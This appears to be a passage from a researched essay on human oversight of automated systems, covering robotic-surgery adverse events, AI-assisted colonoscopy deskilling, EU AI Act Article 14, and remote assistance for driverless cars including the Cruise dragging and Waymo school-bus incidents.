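A 2024 review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared since 2015 classified 42 at level 1 autonomy, four at level 2 and three at level 3. In July 2025 a Johns Hopkins University team reported that a more autonomous experimental robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon steering it. The organs were outside the body and did not bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment did not show how the robot would cope with an emergency.

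The largest set of failure reports concerns robots that surgeons control directly, chiefly the da Vinci system. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used software to search reports in the FDA's database and found 10,624 events between 2000 and 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7 per cent of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6 per cent.

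In 7.3 per cent of the reports, the team stopped using the robot and finished the operation by other means, and in 3.1 per cent the team restarted the system. Surgeons can do this because they and their colleagues are already following the operation and can work without the robot. This is much closer to an ordinary handover than to a grey zone, although the delay may still harm the patient.

These reports cannot be used to determine whether robots make surgery safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that hospitals and manufacturers under-report, that the narratives often omit causes, and that the data do not allow a comparison with surgery by hand. The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths in the database. Between 2006 and 2013, reports increased about 32-fold while operations increased tenfold, but the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000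 operations. Changes in reporting could explain much of the increase in reports. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had 2.2 times the rate of injuries, deaths and conversions to other methods found in gynaecology and urology, but those operations are also more complex.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still treats this as the most comprehensive set of figures, although the newest are more than a decade old. Later studies cover particular operations. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (2024), Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues found 546 events in reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 56 per cent.

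### Operating from another city

In telesurgery, the surgeon controls a robot from a distance, with a two-way delay like that in remotely operated vehicles (see the next section). An instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 1 millimetre during a 0.05-second delay and 10 millimetres during a half-second delay, before the surgeon can see where it went. In 2014, Song Xu and colleagues reported that medical students performed simulated tasks best with delays below about 0.2 seconds, and that delays of 0.8 seconds or more made surgery unfeasible.

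Ground networks can now keep delays well below that limit. A Chinese trial published in *The BMJ* in January 2026 randomly assigned 72 patients having prostate or kidney operations to a surgeon in the same hospital or one up to 2,800 kilometres away. Network delays were about 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, and remote surgery was no less reliable than local surgery. Satellite links are slower. In January 2025 Chinese state media reported liver operations over a satellite link with a round trip of nearly 150,000 kilometres, which takes about half a second at the speed of light. Surgeons can compensate by moving slowly and waiting for the picture to catch up, but not when they need to react quickly.

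On a good ground network, the delay is therefore a smaller worry than losing the link. About half of the trial's patients had remote surgery. Even if no serious failure occurred in 36 operations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in twelve. Patients depend on a second surgical team beside them that is ready to take over, so telesurgery brings expertise to a distant hospital but still requires surgeons there.

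### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Most evidence on fading skill comes from pilots and laboratory volunteers, but in 2025 a study of doctors attracted wide attention. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

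Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The detection rate of 19 experienced doctors fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, confirmed these results but found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

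Nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random, so seasonal changes, a different mix of patients or another trend could account for the result. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. In that period, the detection rate with AI was only about 25 per cent, lower than the same doctors' unaided rate in the first period. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, although they could change where they look within days.

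AI seems to help while it is on. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analysed 17,604 examinations and found an adenoma detection rate of 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and AI did not improve detection of advanced adenomas. Such a comparison cannot reveal deskilling, because if the doctors' unaided performance had dropped since they began using AI, the software would look more useful than it was.

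Trainees may respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who learned with AI later performed better examinations, but they studied only six people. A stronger test of deskilling would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then have both groups work without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes a prospective Norwegian trial of deskilling, which counts examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

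### Article 14 and its critics

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under the same article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

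These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022 he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency can point to the overseer instead of fixing or dropping the algorithm. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that Article 14 of the EU AI Act only partly accounts for how much the overseer's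 role can vary. Some overseers can only stop a system, others make the final choice from its suggestions, and others work with it throughout.

A stop button would have given the Tyler operator the formal power to interrupt the Therac-25, but the overdose would have been over before she could press it. Colonoscopy software poses a different problem. The doctor can easily ignore a mark on the screen, but has to find unaided any growth that the software fails to mark, and the power to override the software does not preserve the skill this takes.

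Green's objection applies less strongly to medical devices than to the court and welfare algorithms he had in mind. The AI Act requires risk management, accuracy and robustness in addition to human oversight, and European device law requires clinical evidence, so a manufacturer cannot offer a human overseer in place of a working product. The danger is that it will rely on the overseer to catch the remaining failures without checking that the overseer does so, as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

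Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its overseers can do the job before relying on them. For a device, that would mean testing ordinary clinicians on realistic failures and measuring how many they catch in time, including at night and during busy shifts. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which could support such tests, but it does not prescribe any.

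## Supervision from a distant control room, 2018 to 2026

Level 4 cars do not need a driver, but the companies that run them employ people in offices, sometimes on another continent, who watch the road through the car's cameras and help from a distance. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what these workers do. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Markey's office published all seven companies' replies in one document.

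### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle's software keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff only assist; the seventh, Tesla, also lets its staff drive.

Waymo, which runs more than 3,000 cars in six American cities, described a typical request in its reply:

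1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a question to a pool of agents.
2. An agent with the right certification looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
3. Meanwhile the software keeps control of the car, and it usually settles the question itself before the agent answers.
4. If advice does arrive, the software compares it with what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.

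The whole exchange takes seconds, and the agent then waits for a question from another car.

This arrangement largely avoids the problem that Mackworth studied, because the agents respond to questions instead of watching for rare failures. But they start each case without having seen what led up to it. Nobody is watching for mistakes that the software fails to detect, and a car sends no question when it misreads a scene with high confidence.

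The line between advice and driving is also not sharp. A Motional agent can propose two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. The agent then largely decides where the car goes, although the software still decides when it can move and whether to stop for a pedestrian. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stranded car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it off a fast road. The company said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

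### What distance takes away

In 2021 Clare Mutzenich and colleagues examined how situation awareness differs for the remote operator of a car. A driver builds a picture of the road over minutes and also feels the car brake, tilt and slide. A remote operator may start with no picture and has to build one from a screen. The cameras may not cover the spot that matters, and a flat image makes gaps and speeds harder to judge.

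In a related study that year, the same group showed ten people eight videos of driving scenes. When each video stopped, people described what they had seen, what was happening and what might happen next, moving back and forth among the three rather than taking them in order. The study was small and had no driving task, so it cannot show how well remote operators perform. It does suggest that a still picture would be a poor basis for advice, because people use movement and guesses about the next few seconds to understand a scene.

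Drone crews had met these problems earlier. Commands sent by satellite can take a second or more to produce a visible result, so the US Air Force used separate crews near the runway for take-offs and landings. In April 2006 an American border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot's console froze and he moved to the one beside it. The lever that had adjusted the camera from the second console now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cut-off position. The engine stopped because he had not matched the levers before switching, as the checklist required. He saw the drone losing height but did not work out why in time, whereas a pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine stop.

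### How delay affects control

Ferrell and Sheridan studied delay in the early 1960s by having people operate a mechanical hand whose movements lagged behind their own. Like surgeons on a slow link, people learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result, then move again. This method works for a robot that stays still between commands, but a remote driver can use it only at very low speed, because a moving car keeps going while the driver waits.

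At 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, a command that takes 250 milliseconds to arrive takes effect only after the car has travelled

*10 × 0.25 = 2.5 m*

An equal delay in the camera image doubles this to 5 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. In a simulator experiment published in 2010, James Davis and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory found that such delays made driving less accurate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the seven companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

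Markey's office collected these one-way delays. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office argues that the spread shows each company setting its own safety threshold. But the 300-millisecond figure comes from remote driving, and the office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, a round trip of 300 milliseconds adds little. A car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 50 metres in those five seconds, so it needs to be stationary or able to check that the advice still fits the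 scene. Most of Motional's requests, for example, come from cars that have stopped or are moving very slowly.

The delay matters more for Tesla, which does drive cars remotely, but the company gave no figure for it. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, and at that speed a car travels about 1.1 metres during a 250-millisecond delay.

### The Cruise car that did not wait

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired, later reconstructed what its car did:

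1. It braked hard but ran her over, and stopped with her underneath.
2. Its software detected a collision but classified it as an impact from the side. For that kind of crash, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of the traffic.
3. It moved off without waiting for anyone in the control room and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.
4. It stopped again when the software noticed a wheel slipping and treated this as a mechanical fault.

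The woman survived with severe injuries. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras showed her lower legs from the first impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. Someone watching that footage might well have realised that the car must not move.

The car covered those 20 feet in a few seconds, so a remote worker could hardly have stopped it once it was moving and would have had to decide beforehand. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, Cruise had automated the manoeuvre at about level 7, where the person hears about an action afterwards. At level 5, the car would not have moved until somebody approved it.

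Cruise had its rule because a car stopped in traffic after a minor bump can cause a second crash. But waiting does much less harm than moving when somebody may be trapped, and the software could not reliably tell a minor bump from a collision that had trapped someone. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

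### A wrong answer in Austin

In a more recent case, a car did stop and wait for help, but the help was wrong. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. The sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account:

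1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The agent was under no time pressure because the stationary car could have stayed where it was. The agent had the authority to give the right answer but either lacked the information or misread it. The NTSB has not yet determined why, or published how long the agent took or what the screen showed.

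Neither a slow connection nor the lack of an American driving licence seems likely to explain the agent's mistake, though Markey's office asks about both. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's American centres have a typical delay of 150 milliseconds, in which the view of a bus loading children would not change much. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, which Markey considers a risk, but moving all the agents to the United States would not have prevented this mistake.

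NHTSA opened its first evaluation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove round a school bus that children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November and knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's schools reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. By then, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

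Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis. However, a fault in shared software can recur throughout a fleet, unlike a single driver's mistake at a stop arm.

On Friday 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). NHTSA found that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It is also unclear how many of the other violations involved a wrong answer from an agent. A fix to the driving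 software would not correct such answers, although better recognition of buses would make the question necessary less often.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. The company told Markey that its staff drive a car remotely only as a last resort and only from a standstill. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes under remote control.

| When and where | Speed | What the car hit |
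|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | A kerb and then a metal fence |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | A temporary barricade at a construction site |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump on a grassy slope |
| August 2026, Dallas | About 0.4 mph | A parked SUV |
| August 2026, Austin | About 1 mph | A large rubbish container |

The first two crashes became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding its crash descriptions. In both, a safety monitor on board had asked for help, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. It is unclear whether the monitor could have stopped the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the Houston crash, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the August crashes.

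All five cars hit stationary objects at low speed, so the remote drivers did not need fast reflexes. In Dallas the car was squeezing between a concrete mixer and the SUV at 0.4 mph, or about 9 centimetres every half second. Delay may have contributed in such a tight gap, but the gap was probably harder to judge on a screen. Tesla described the Houston stump as hidden. Its 10 mph limit seems to have kept the damage small, but its drivers still seem to have lacked a good enough view.

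Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because the data consist of crash reports. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes in 50 remote drives would be alarming, but five minor scrapes in 50,000 would be a good record.

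### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send questions and how many send them at once.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour, at random times, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, the number of busy agents is

*3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25*

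Random variation would add or subtract about 5, the square root of 25, in a typical moment. Seventy agents would then practically never be too few. But if 1,000 cars need help at the same moment, clearing the queue takes

*1,000 × 30 / 70 ≈ 430 seconds*

or about seven minutes. If the situation is confusing and each request takes two minutes, it takes nearly half an hour. Extra agents shorten the queue, but a company that staffed for the worst moment would pay most of them to do nothing the rest of the time.

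Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm this. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Those figures need confirmation, because the same article misdescribes the question in the Austin case.

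Waymo treats stopping as the safe response to uncertainty. That is usually true for one car, but dozens of stopped cars can block a fire engine. Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests to remote agents. This is better than relying on more agents, because a blackout then no longer causes a queue of requests.

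None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo's staffing puts only a loose upper limit on the rate. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each request could answer 120 in that hour, so the cars could be sending as many as one every 2.8 miles. In November 2023 Cruise told CNBC that its cars requested help about every four to five miles, and that it had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars. A small workforce therefore does not show that the cars rarely need help, especially if each answer takes only a few seconds.

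Waymo argues that the number of requests is not very informative, since the software resolves the vast majority before an agent replies, and says that requests per mile have fallen. It also treats the figures as trade secrets. Motional gave one partial figure, saying that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. This shows that the software has improved at one task, but total requests may not have fallen, because other problems could have replaced those obstacles.

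Waymo is right that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of dependence. Better measures would be how often an answer changed what the car did and how often that answer was wrong. Markey asked the companies for the share of sessions in which a person's input altered the driving plan, but they did not provide that either.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

The companies' main defence is that the software on board stays responsible for driving and can reject a dangerous suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that received a suggested path, detected a cyclist about to enter it, and waited until the cyclist had gone. Zoox says its cars would not follow advice based on an outdated picture if that advice conflicted with what the sensors detect. Aurora designs its lorries to do something safe on their own, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody answers.

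Waymo also cites its safety record, reporting 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers have in the same areas. This is the strongest part of its defence, because the total includes any such crashes that bad advice helped to cause. But the company made the comparison itself, and an average over all driving can hide a weakness in a rare situation, such as encountering a school bus that is loading children.

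Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, replies that remote work is critical to safety if a worker's mistake can contribute to a crash, whatever the company calls the work. He argues that the worker's training and conditions should reflect that. Such a mistake had already occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider who had started to turn lost control and fell, although the car did not touch the moped.

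The two positions conflict less once advice the car can check is separated from advice it cannot. The companies' defence is strongest for suggested paths, because the software can recognise obstacles and so can test a path against its sensors. Koopman's argument is strongest for questions about what something is or means. The car asks these because it could not interpret the scene, so it has no similar way to test the answer. In Austin, the car could have rejected the agent's "No" only if it had already determined that the signals were active.

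When a car is already stationary and a wrong answer could put children at risk, designers could require a second agent's answer before the car moves off. The second agent should not see the first one's answer, since the second nurse in the Edmonton chemotherapy case checked a pump rate and still missed the error. This would delay some journeys and increase the agents' workload, which is another reason to limit it to questions with serious consequences.

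The agents' working conditions also affect how often they answer wrongly. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance. Such an audit can show that a company trains its agents as it claims to, but Waymo has not published how often trained agents are wrong.

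### American, British and German rules

| Country | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal standard. Some states set conditions for driverless permits | No federal standard. States decide |
| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators, with full implementation planned for 2027 | No specific law yet |
| Germany | Allowed since 2021 under a "technical supervisor" | Allowed in approved areas since December 2025, as a five-year trial |

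In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, but no federal rule covers remote agents' training, licences, delays or numbers. California requires companies to train remote operators and keep a communication link with each driverless car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

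Britain's Act makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey when nobody in the vehicle could take charge, though much will depend on the detailed regulations. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government ban remote driving on public roads when nobody in the vehicle can take over, unless the company has special permission. It also advised against allowing people to drive remotely from abroad. It wanted to protect remote drivers from prosecution for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection, which would prevent some of the misplaced blame that Elish described.

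German law defines the remote supervisor's job most precisely. The "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off and to approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue, but does not have to watch it continuously. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people and must stop safely instead. This makes the American companies' promise a legal requirement, but leaves the same gap, because the vehicle can rule out only manoeuvres it detects as dangerous.

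None of the three countries limits how many vehicles one assistant may support. A single number would be hard to justify, because the right ratio depends on how often the vehicles need help and how many could need it at once. A regulator could instead require each company to show how long its vehicles would wait for help during a citywide power cut, and what they would block in the meantime.
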